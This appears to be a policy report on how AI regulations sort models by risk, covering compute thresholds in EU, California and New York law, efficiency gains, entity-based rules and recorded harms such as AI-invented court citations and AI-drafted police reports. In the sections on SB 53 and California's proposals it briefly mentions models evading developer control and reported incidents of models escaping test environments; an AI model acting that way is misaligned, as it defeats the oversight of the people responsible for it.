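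Testing for such abilities takes a lot of work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in their success rates measures how much the model helps. Nobody can run this trial on every model, so lawmakers need an easy way to decide which models to test.

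### Why lawmakers count operations

Most rules that sort AI by capability use training compute as the measure. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* explains that, for a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability and is fairly easy to define, measure and verify. The biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts small developers. A developer can also estimate how much compute it will use before it starts training.

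LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* calls a separate legal category for the most advanced models one of the few concrete proposals on which industry and government have mostly agreed, although the labels differ. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, referred to "dual-use foundation models" and asked for reports on models above 10^26 operations. Others say "frontier models", and the EU says models "with systemic risk".

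### The EU's systemic-risk models

The AI Act puts a general-purpose model in its top tier if the model has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. Nobody can measure this directly, so Article 51 creates a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, which the provider can rebut. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

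A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission can also place a model below 10^25 in the tier, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII lists the criteria for this decision:

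- the number of parameters, the training data and the compute
- the kinds of input and output that the model handles
- its results on benchmarks, along with its autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- its number of registered end users.

Reach and user numbers approximate the number of uses in the expected-harm formula, not capability, so a moderately capable model with a huge audience could in principle end up in the tier.

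Providers of these models have four duties beyond those for all general-purpose models. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents to the AI Office; and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and intrusion. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 turns these duties into procedures and names four risks that signatories must always examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

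### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, classifies developers by training compute and company size. According to the National Law Review, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

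Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. Large frontier developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks of using their models internally. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from weapons, from cyberattacks or serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or from a model evading its developer's control.

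SB 53 regulates by disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says that lawmakers may entrench bad policies by acting too early or leave people exposed by waiting. According to the report, SB 53 addresses this problem by making companies produce evidence that can inform later laws. Much of that evidence will not be public, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use assessments from the state's public records law.

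New York and Illinois have followed California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting in all three states. The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent over $100 million on training compute, and it expressly included models that learn from a larger model's output (distillation). Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's.

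| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25, as a presumption | 10^26, fixed | 10^26, fixed |
| Company size | No test | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Main duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Deadline for incident reports | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
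| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| In force | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

The laws differ most in how easily their thresholds can be changed. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act lets the Commission amend the thresholds by delegated act to reflect advances such as better algorithms and hardware. The Commission doesn't appear to have done so yet. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have given the state's Attorney General a similar power, but legislators removed it and instead asked the Department of Technology for yearly recommendations, according to a State Assembly analysis. The first are due by 1 January 2027, and only the legislature can act on them.

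Californian officials already want stricter rules. On 18 November the state recommended state-set safety standards, independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom also wants authority to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors. The announcement cites dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped from test environments. On 7 December legislators introduced AB 1, which would lower SB 53's compute threshold to 10^25 and place outside evaluators inside the companies. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a newsletter post that reviews and endorses AB 1, also covers SB 27, a harsher companion bill that could limit how much computing power developers devote to AI research.

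### The argument over a federal line

Congress hasn't passed a frontier-model law. Officials in the executive branch are considering a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. Lawfare notes that proposals so far include little detail about how it would work.

Anthropic has drafted its own federal bill. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the authorities could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, much the same test as California's. The draft would treat models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who used to advise President Trump on AI, says this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches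 Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He puts leading models near 10^27 operations, a hundred times higher, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

His figure looks too high for at least one leading company. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, discloses that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. Kaplan adds that outsiders' estimates have usually been too high.

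In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum thread about the essay, a commenter notes that Anthropic's very largest models could still be above the 10^26 threshold, even if most of its models are below it. The thread also relays an Anthropic researcher's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which a model learns by trial and reward. California counts that stage too, so a Claude model below 10^26 isn't a "frontier model" under SB 53, and Anthropic has no legal duty to publish a report on it. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so it would still cover the models above 10^25.

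### What compute says about capability

Kaplan was answering a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits based partly on "pretraining loss". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan thinks pretraining loss is a poor limit on its own because it doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

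Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives some of Kaplan's figures. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. The comparison is rough, because companies measure loss on different text and the index mixes test conditions. Kaplan also warns that a limit that covers only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety risks.

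The figures show that two models can be alike at the end of pretraining and quite different on release. Caputo (2025) had expected trouble for compute rules for a different reason. He argued that regulators could predict a model's abilities from its inputs only while developers kept scaling up pretraining, and that this era seemed to be ending. It hasn't ended. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. But capability scores haven't sped up to match, so his worry about predicting abilities from inputs holds up better than his forecast about pretraining.

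Compute still matters, and Kaplan himself calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is a decent guide to which models of the same generation are strongest, but a poor one across generations because developers keep learning to build more capable models with less compute.

### The efficiency sum

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly that happens. They fitted one scale to the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, then modelled capability as

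capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To find k they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family share a recipe and differ mainly in size. They then measured how fast b had risen among leading models. The compute needed for a given capability had fallen about sixfold a year.

On that estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^25 (10^26 ÷ 6) a year from now and about 2.8 × 10^24 (10^26 ÷ 36) in two years. The two-year figure is below both the EU's and California's thresholds.

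Ho and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The three families gave central figures of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range ran from no gain at all to fiftyfold. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, which they couldn't test. The choice matters a good deal for how long a threshold lasts:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until below 10^25 |
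|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^26 | 10^26 | Never |
| 4 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 20 months |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| 20 times | 5 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| 50 times | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

This is awkward for AB 1, a California bill from December 2026 that would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would by then take about 1.4 × 10^25. The new threshold would cover it for only about two more months.

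In the same model, with the average value of k, ten times more compute adds about 0.39 points on the scale, and leading models gain about 0.55 points a year. The gap between the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26 therefore equals around eight months of progress.

### Dangerous models and leading models

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is to catch every model that can help with a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall about sixfold a year, because efficiency gains reduce the compute needed to train an equally dangerous model. If the aim is to catch only the leading companies, as Sacks wants, the threshold has to rise whenever those companies train bigger models.

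The EU's law combines a relative standard with a fixed compute threshold of 10^25 operations. It defines "high-impact capabilities" relative to the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the definition as others overtake it, even though it is no less able to help an attacker. SB 53 has a similar problem because it defines catastrophic risk by absolute harm but chooses which models to cover by a compute threshold that is supposed to mark the frontier. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, likes SB 53 because it is narrow, but thinks its value depends on California updating that threshold.

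The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write an adjustable definition based on the capabilities that matter for the risks in question. Capabilities are the right thing to measure, but California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires state officials to consider each year whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, whether the test is simple and whether outsiders can verify it. A capability-based definition does badly on these criteria, because a developer can't run capability tests on a model that doesn't exist yet, and people will argue about the results. Compute does better, though Kaplan's remark about inflated estimates suggests that outsiders can't verify it very well either.

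A sensible compromise would use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must run basic capability tests, and base the expensive duties on the results. The EU comes closer to this than California because the European Commission can add a dangerous model to the regulated tier and remove a harmless one. Under California's SB 53, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations does not count as a frontier model, even if tests show that it could help build a weapon.

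### Regulating the developer

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that frontier AI laws should apply to large AI developers rather than to individual models. They suggest triggers for coverage such as a company's yearly spending on AI research. The rules would cover how the company works, including how it tests models, protects them from theft and uses them internally. Banking regulators similarly supervise a bank as well as its loans.

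An entity rule works well for the situation Anthropic disclosed. A company that spends billions on AI is covered whether training its latest model took 9 × 10^25 operations or 2 × 10^26, and it can't avoid the rule by training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The rule also covers models that are never sold, which matters if some of the danger arises during internal testing. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its revenue test and its reports on internal use.

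Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. A start-up with billions from investors but no revenue would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, even if it trained the world's most capable model. A threshold based on research spending avoids that problem but still misses small developers, which will be able to build models with dangerous abilities as training becomes more efficient. If a training run costs $100 million today, the price of computing stays the same and efficiency improves sixfold a year, training an equally capable model will cost about $17 million in a year and $2.8 million in two.

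Defenders of the entity approach can reply that large companies will usually reach new capabilities first. If those companies have to report what their models can do, governments and software makers get a year or two to prepare before smaller developers catch up. This is a good argument for entity rules as an early warning, but it is weaker if a large company publishes a model for anyone to download. Ball joined the White House science office after writing the paper and now works at OpenAI, which any such rule would cover.

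### Is safety a property of a model?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole approach in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*. They argue that nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing the context of its use. If someone asks for a persuasive email, the model has no information about whether a shop or a fraudster will send it, and the harm may lie in a link that the fraudster adds later. They think a model that nobody can misuse is as unrealistic as a computer that nobody can misuse. They would put most defences, such as email filters, outside the model.

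The HAWK result supports them up to a point. The ability that would have helped a thief also helped expose a weak scheme before anyone relied on it. But the result took $100,000 of computing after training, which no law that counts training compute includes. A safety test with a budget of $1,000 might have found nothing and led testers to call the model harmless.

Their argument is strongest where outside defences are cheap and quick. An email filter can stop a million phishing messages, but there is no comparable filter for a new pathogen, and a vaccine takes months. For such hazards, the developer's decision about access may be the best chance to prevent harm, and the developer can't undo it after publishing the model's parameters. Crossing a compute threshold requires a developer to look for dangers; it doesn't mean the model is unsafe. A good test can also include context, as the trials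 with novices do. The better conclusion from the essay is that testing should continue after release, because people find new tools and uses for a model. The EU's duties already continue after release.

### A weak model in a courtroom

Compute thresholds don't cover the harm that a weak model does when a court uses it badly. Suppose the court in the eviction dispute replaces the large commercial model its judge has been using with a small one on its own server, to keep case files confidential. Training the small model took 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of California's. Serious mistakes appear in 6 of every 100 summaries it writes, compared with 2 for the large model. If staff still catch nine mistakes in ten, the number that get through in 1,000 summaries rises from two to six.

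The court has tripled its errors by moving to a model in a lower tier. Capability tiers can rank models backwards by their risk of ordinary mistakes, since more capable models usually make fewer of them. But people may trust a better model more and check it less, which would offset some of the gain.

Size thresholds don't help here either. The small model's developer might be a university with no revenue from AI, and the harm to a tenant who wrongly loses her home falls far short of 50 injuries or $1 billion in damage. Software like COMPAS needs so little computation that an ordinary laptop could train it.

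## How well the tiers match the harms on record

Lawmakers who choose to regulate AI by user, task or capability are predicting where harm will come from. Courts, researchers and journalists have recorded enough mistakes by chatbots and similar tools to check some of those predictions. The evidence is good for invented court cases, thinner for police reports and rather old for speech transcription.

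### Invented cases in court

Language models sometimes make up court decisions, complete with judges' names and quotations. In the best-known example, from 2023, two New York lawyers representing a client in a suit against the airline Avianca cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the airline and the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

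The fullest record of such incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. He generally includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. He had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, sorted the 1,492 American entries by who had used the AI.

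| Who used the AI | US entries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 885 | 59% |
| Lawyers, including government lawyers | 587 | 39% |
| Others, such as judges, prosecutors and expert witnesses | About 20 | 1% |

The number of judges is small, but there is no exact figure because a few entries name both a judge and a lawyer and fall in the second row. England seems to follow the same pattern. According to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems. The Guardian reports that most AI errors in court there come from people without a lawyer, often in employment tribunals.

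The European Commission's draft guidelines leave nearly all of these users outside the high-risk entry on courts. If errors in the EU follow the American pattern, the entry covers the users responsible for about one in 75 recorded cases.

This comparison is unfair to the entry in one respect, because the database includes only errors that somebody caught. Judges' errors are harder to catch than the parties' errors, so the database probably understates how common they are.

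Judges' errors also do more damage. If all of the roughly 20 remaining American entries involved judges, each judge's error would have to do about 74 times as much harm as a party's for the total harm from each group to match. That is not absurd, since many parties get only a warning, and the median is $3,000 among the lawyers' cases with a dollar figure. But in April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on four cases and a piece of legal scholarship that didn't exist. In May the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a criminal case after a prosecutor and a judge both relied on invented decisions.

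People without lawyers can also lose a lot. In 2023 a court in Maine dismissed a self-represented litigant's complaint against a mortgage company, partly because of two invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay legal costs. This April the Iowa Court of Appeals treated another litigant's arguments as waived because she offered no valid authority for them. The neighbour in the eviction example could face the same outcome if she took her chatbot's answer to court.

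Fabricated citations may be in decline. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better models, and he doesn't think there are many cases, "all things considered". Some of the apparent fall is probably due to the time it takes to find cases. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but only 117 entries date from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were older decisions. Fake citations are also the easiest legal error to spot. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, notes that AI also produces arguments that quietly hurt the client, and few of these will reach a database.

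A task-based rule for legal research would cover more of the tools involved than the EU's entry does. Most of the American lawyers' cases don't record which tool the lawyer used, but Vaquill found a named tool in 117 entries. About 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 name products sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel or Westlaw. Companies built those products for legal work, so they can hardly call that use unforeseen.

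### Two orders that judges withdrew

In the summer of 2025 two US federal judges issued orders that their staff had drafted with AI. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the orders misquoted state law, mentioned people unconnected to the case and attributed invented quotations to defendants.

In New Jersey, an intern used ChatGPT for legal research in a securities case. The judge, Neals (2025), wrote to the courts' administrative office that his policy already banned generative AI for research and drafting, and that someone had published an early draft by mistake. Defence lawyers pointed out errors in the opinion 22 days later, and he withdrew it. In Mississippi, a law clerk used Perplexity, an AI search service, to help draft an order that temporarily blocked a state law. The judge, Wingate (2025), wrote that this draft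 had also skipped the usual review. The court replaced the order three days later, after the defendants asked for a correction.

Both tools were general products that anyone could use, so the EU entry on courts would apply to them only if their makers' materials included court work in the tools' purpose. The US memo on federal agencies doesn't cover courts. A stricter tier might have made the tools more accurate, but it would not have stopped an intern from breaking a rule or a draft from going out unchecked, the failures that both judges blamed.

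Prosecutors have since made similar mistakes. Stanford CIS (2025) found no prosecutors among the American entries in an earlier copy of Charlotin's database, but the Georgia case involved one. In England, a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that didn't exist. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the Guardian's understanding that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search, so the prosecutor may never have decided to use a chatbot. A regulator would probably find it hard to put that search in a strict tier without putting every search engine there.

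### Police reports that AI drafts

The best-studied tool for writing police reports is Draft One, from the body-camera maker Axon. An officer enters basic details, such as the type of crime and whether there was an arrest. The software transcribes the camera's audio, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft report. The officer then edits the draft and confirms that it's accurate. Axon says the drafts can contain deliberate errors for officers to correct, to make them read the text.

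*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) tested whether Draft One saves time. The researchers randomly assigned 42 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire, to use it and 43 to write reports as before. Across 755 reports, the time from opening a report to submitting it did not differ significantly between the groups. A comparison using a full year of data and 6,084 reports gave the same result.

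Axon's publicity had quoted an officer whose agency spent 82% less time on reports, which would save about 45 minutes on the trial's average of about 55. The trial was large enough to detect a saving of ten minutes if each report counts as an independent observation. The reports aren't quite independent, because 85 officers wrote all of them, so the researchers could have missed a modest saving, but they are very unlikely to have missed one of 45 minutes.

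For risk tiers, accuracy matters more than speed. The ACLU, which opposes these tools, describes a later study by some of the same researchers. The researchers gave 80 reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One, to 92 senior officers who had spent an average of 22 years approving reports. The officers couldn't tell which reports involved AI. They rated the AI-assisted ones about the same overall but significantly worse on accuracy, at roughly the 36th percentile instead of the 50th.

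That finding is weaker than it sounds. The officers scored five qualities, and the accuracy result had a p-value of 0.038. If there were no real difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 4% of the time. With five independent measures, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The officers also judged how accurate a report seemed rather than comparing it with the recording.

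Axon compared 200 reports written by officers alone with 80 from Draft One and found them similar in completeness, neutrality and objectivity, but the company has an interest in that result. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026), a paper on language models in policing, lists "lack of ground truth" among the risks. To verify a report, somebody would have to check each sentence against the footage, and even the footage leaves things out.

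These studies used older models, so today's drafts may well be better. The tools are spreading quickly. *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025) describes a similar system on trial with 326 police agencies.

These tools probably fall outside the EU's high-risk tier, and the US memo doesn't apply to local forces such as Manchester's. The EU's entry on evidence also applies only during an open investigation or prosecution, but an officer may write a report before either begins.

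Officers also use ordinary chatbots. One English detective uploaded a transcript of a mother's interviews to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for the most "tear-jerking" statement possible, to get the offender the highest sentence. The statement was meant to tell the court how the crime had affected the victim's side, in their own words. Bot Mutiny reports that the Court of Appeal condemned the practice but left the four-year sentence in place, and that the force removed the officer from frontline duty. The EU's law doesn't apply in England, and its list would probably have missed this use anyway, since the officer was not assessing anyone's evidence.

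A case from Chicago tests the US memo more directly. In a November 2025 ruling on immigration agents' use of force, federal judge Sara Ellis noted that an agent had given ChatGPT a brief description and several images and asked it to write a report. The memo applied because the agent worked for the federal government. But its list of presumed high-impact uses doesn't include report writing, so this use would have counted as high-impact only if the agency had concluded that ChatGPT's text was a principal basis for a later decision.

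### Transcripts

Researchers usually measure speech-to-text software by its word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

In 2020 a Stanford-led team tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Current systems are much better, but the gap shows that an overall average can hide a group whose words the software regularly gets wrong.

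The error rate also gives every word equal weight. If the software drops "not" from a witness's statement "I did not hit him", the rate is 20%, the same as if it drops "um" from "Um, I did hit him", although only the first mistake reverses the meaning.

Some systems also add things that nobody said. *Careless Whisper*, a 2024 study by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, found invented phrases or whole sentences in about 1% of the transcripts that OpenAI's Whisper made from thousands of short recordings. About 38% of the inventions were harmful, for example because they added violence to an innocent remark. Inventions were more common where speakers paused for longer, as a frightened witness or someone speaking a second language might. Many of the people recorded had aphasia, a language disorder, so the rate for ordinary hearings could be lower. But if a system invented something in one of every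 100 ten-second passages, a transcript of five hours of speech would contain about 18 inventions.

The European Commission's draft keeps court transcription outside the high-risk tier, even though errors could affect people's rights, because a transcription tool doesn't research or interpret anything. The system in the draft's example does a little more than record speech, since it separates speakers and corrects legal terms and names. If it attributes a lawyer's question to the witness, "You were at the flat" could become an admission.

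The exclusion follows from the list's wording, but it's harder to justify as a judgement about risk, because a judge who reads the transcript months later may have no reason to replay the audio. The Commission says the answer could change if AI also summarises the transcript. This puts the summary under scrutiny but not necessarily the transcript it relies on.

### Can people apply the tiers consistently?

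A tier can match harm only if people agree on which systems belong in it. In 2023 appliedAI, a German institute that promotes the use of AI, applied the drafts of the AI Act at the time to 106 systems that companies were using or developing. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% weren't, and couldn't decide about the other 40%. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%, while the European Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

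The study didn't measure disagreement between raters, but its figures allow a rough estimate. If two companies rating the same systems agreed on every clear case and guessed at random on the rest, they would disagree on about half of the unclear 40%, or 20% of all systems. Another German study from 2023, by Hauer, Krafft and colleagues, found that the law would regulate only about 30% of the systems it looked at, and that many provisions were too vague to apply with confidence.

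Lawmakers have since added the filter for minor tasks, and the Commission has published its long list of examples. These should settle many doubts, such as whether a tool that proofreads judgments is high-risk, but they have also raised new ones about general assistants. In a December 2025 report on high-risk AI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights drew on interviews with providers and deployers in areas such as policing, asylum and public benefits. It found that many didn't know how to assess risks to rights beyond data protection and discrimination, and warned that a generous reading of the filter could become a loophole. Relabelling by US agencies points to a similar problem, since a use can change tier when only the form has changed.

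A better test would be to give the same 100 product descriptions to several regulators and companies, with and without the Commission's examples, and count how often they agree. The test would cost little, and the Commission could run it before finalising the guidelines.

### Harm per use and harm in total

Even if everyone agreed on how to classify a system, lawmakers would still have to decide which measure of harm the tiers should be based on. The table below applies the expected-harm formula to a research tool for judges and a legal chatbot for the public. All the inputs are invented, and a severity of 1 is the typical harm from a wrong answer to a member of the public.

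| | Judges' tool | Public legal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 20,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Chance of a serious error | 1% | 1% |
| Chance that it goes uncorrected | 20% | 50% |
| Severity | 50 | 1 |
| Total expected harm | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected harm per use | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The judges' tool does 20 times as much harm per use, but the chatbot does five times as much in total. The EU's entry for courts roughly matches the ranking by harm per use, while China's rule on services that reach the public is closer to the ranking by total harm.

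Whether a duty should be based on harm per use or total harm depends on how its cost grows with use. Human review costs money every time someone uses the tool. If a second person checks each answer and catches half of the errors, preventing one unit of harm takes 20 checks at the court and 400 for the chatbot, so a rule requiring human review should be based on harm per use. A developer pays for a better model only once. If that model cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.9%, it prevents 200 units of harm at the court and 1,000 among the public, so accuracy testing should be based on total harm.

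The EU's high-risk tier requires both human oversight and accuracy testing, so a system is subject to both or neither. Based on these numbers, the chatbot should require accuracy testing but not human oversight.

The totals would be equal if an error by the judges' tool were 250 times as bad as one by the chatbot, rather than 50. Many people would reject the sum because they think no number of small inconveniences can outweigh one wrongful imprisonment. They have a strong case for a minimum standard in courts regardless of how many people use chatbots, but not for ignoring the chatbots.

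The total also leaves out what people would have done without the tool. The neighbour may have no lawyer, so a chatbot that is right 99 times in 100 could be far better than a guess or an old forum post. A judge without the tool would still have a clerk and a library. Testing that makes the public chatbot more accurate helps the neighbour, but a rule that led its maker to have it refuse legal questions would probably harm her.

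Neither figure is useful for catastrophic misuse, because the chance of an attack is mostly guesswork. For the ordinary errors on record, each sorting rule makes its own typical mistakes, placing some uses of AI in too strict a tier and others in too lax a one.

| Sorting rule | Over-inclusion: what it catches needlessly | Under-inclusion: what it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User alone | Payroll software, or grammar checks on a judge's speech | Fake citations from lawyers and people without one, and wrong answers to the public |
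| Task or decision, whoever the user is | Hiring tools whose suggestions a manager reviews carefully | Harm without a listed decision, such as a false transcript, a police report or a wrong deadline |
| User and task together, as in the EU list | Nearly every general assistant, if the Commission keeps its broad reading of "intended purpose" | Lawyers' research tools, court transcription and probably AI-drafted police reports |
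| Agency use and "principal basis", as in the US memo | Office assistants that cautious agencies label as high-impact | Courts, local police and drafts that officials say they have reviewed |
| Reach to the public, as in China | Popular chatbots that people use mainly for stories or recipes | Tools inside courts and police forces |
| Training compute | Powerful models doing routine work, often with fewer errors than small ones | Small models in courtrooms, and scoring software like COMPAS |

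## Placing duties on the institution instead of grading the system

A legislator concerned about courts and police can regulate those institutions instead of grading their software. A court then has the same duties whichever product its staff use and whatever the maker wrote in the manual. In the eviction dispute, a clerk who pastes the case file into a general chatbot would have to take as much care as one who uses a research tool built for judges.

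### Deployers' duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act already puts duties on the organisations that use AI, but most of them apply only if the system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the general ones. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using it and tell the provider and the regulator. A court that used a high-risk tool to help decide the eviction would also have to tell the tenant.

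Unless it has become a provider under Article 25, a court that uses a general chatbot whose maker has properly excluded court work has none of these duties, and the tenant might never learn that AI summarised her case.

Article 27 focuses more directly on public institutions. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, public bodies and private companies that provide public services must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Anyone who uses AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance must do the same. The assessment must cover how and how often the deployer will use the system, which groups it may affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the regulator but doesn't have to wait for approval.

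The European Commission's *Recital 96* notes that private companies can also perform tasks in the public interest, for example in education, healthcare and housing. The duty therefore depends more on the service than on who owns the provider.

The ranking program is high-risk for both employers, but Article 27 requires only the police force to assess its effect on rights. This seems right, because the assessment has to cover every group that the force's use of the program is likely to affect, including people a violent recruit might hurt.

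Public authorities must also register each use of a high-risk system in an EU database, and they may not use a system that its provider hasn't registered. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, a court's entry is public, while entries on police, migration and border systems go into a restricted section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. A journalist could find out from the database which courts use a research tool, but not which police forces use a reoffending score.

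### Authorisation for police face recognition

The AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, except for a few serious purposes. Article 5 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) requires a judge or an independent authority to authorise each use in advance. The police must also have carried out the rights assessment and registered the system, though registration can wait in an emergency. These conditions have applied since February 2025 and depend on how the police use the system, not on whether it is classed as high-risk.

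Article 26 covers searches of recorded images only if the software is high-risk, which software that identifies strangers at a distance normally is. Police who use it to search for a particular suspect need approval from a judge or an administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours. If approval is refused, they must stop using the software for that search and delete the data.

A large exception lets police make the first identification of a potential suspect without approval, as long as they rely on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The American wrongful arrests began with this kind of search, in which officers tried to identify a stranger from a picture. The search that led to Robert Dillon would probably have been exempt.

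Article 26 also forbids police from basing a decision with adverse legal effects solely on a match. Dillon's case also involved a lineup, so officers could have argued that they had more than the match. The duty to record every search in the police file might have helped him more, because a judge who reads the file before signing a warrant can ask how the police got the name.

| Duty in the AI Act | Who has it | Only for high-risk systems? |
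|---|---|---|
| Supporting staff's knowledge of AI | All providers and deployers | No |
| Oversight, monitoring and logs | All deployers | Yes |
| Rights assessment | Public bodies, providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Yes, apart from police use of live face recognition |
| Registering the use | Public authorities | Yes, apart from police use of live face recognition |
| Authorisation for live face recognition | Police | No |
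| Authorisation for later face searches | Police | Yes |

### What the 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's Digital Omnibus of July 2026 delayed Articles 26 and 27 along with the rest of the high-risk rules, so neither applies before December 2027. It didn't rewrite Article 26 or the conditions for live face recognition.

It also made the rights assessment easier by letting a deployer refer to its data-protection impact assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, where that document already meets a requirement. But this won't help with most rights beyond data protection, and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights found that many deployers don't know how to assess those.

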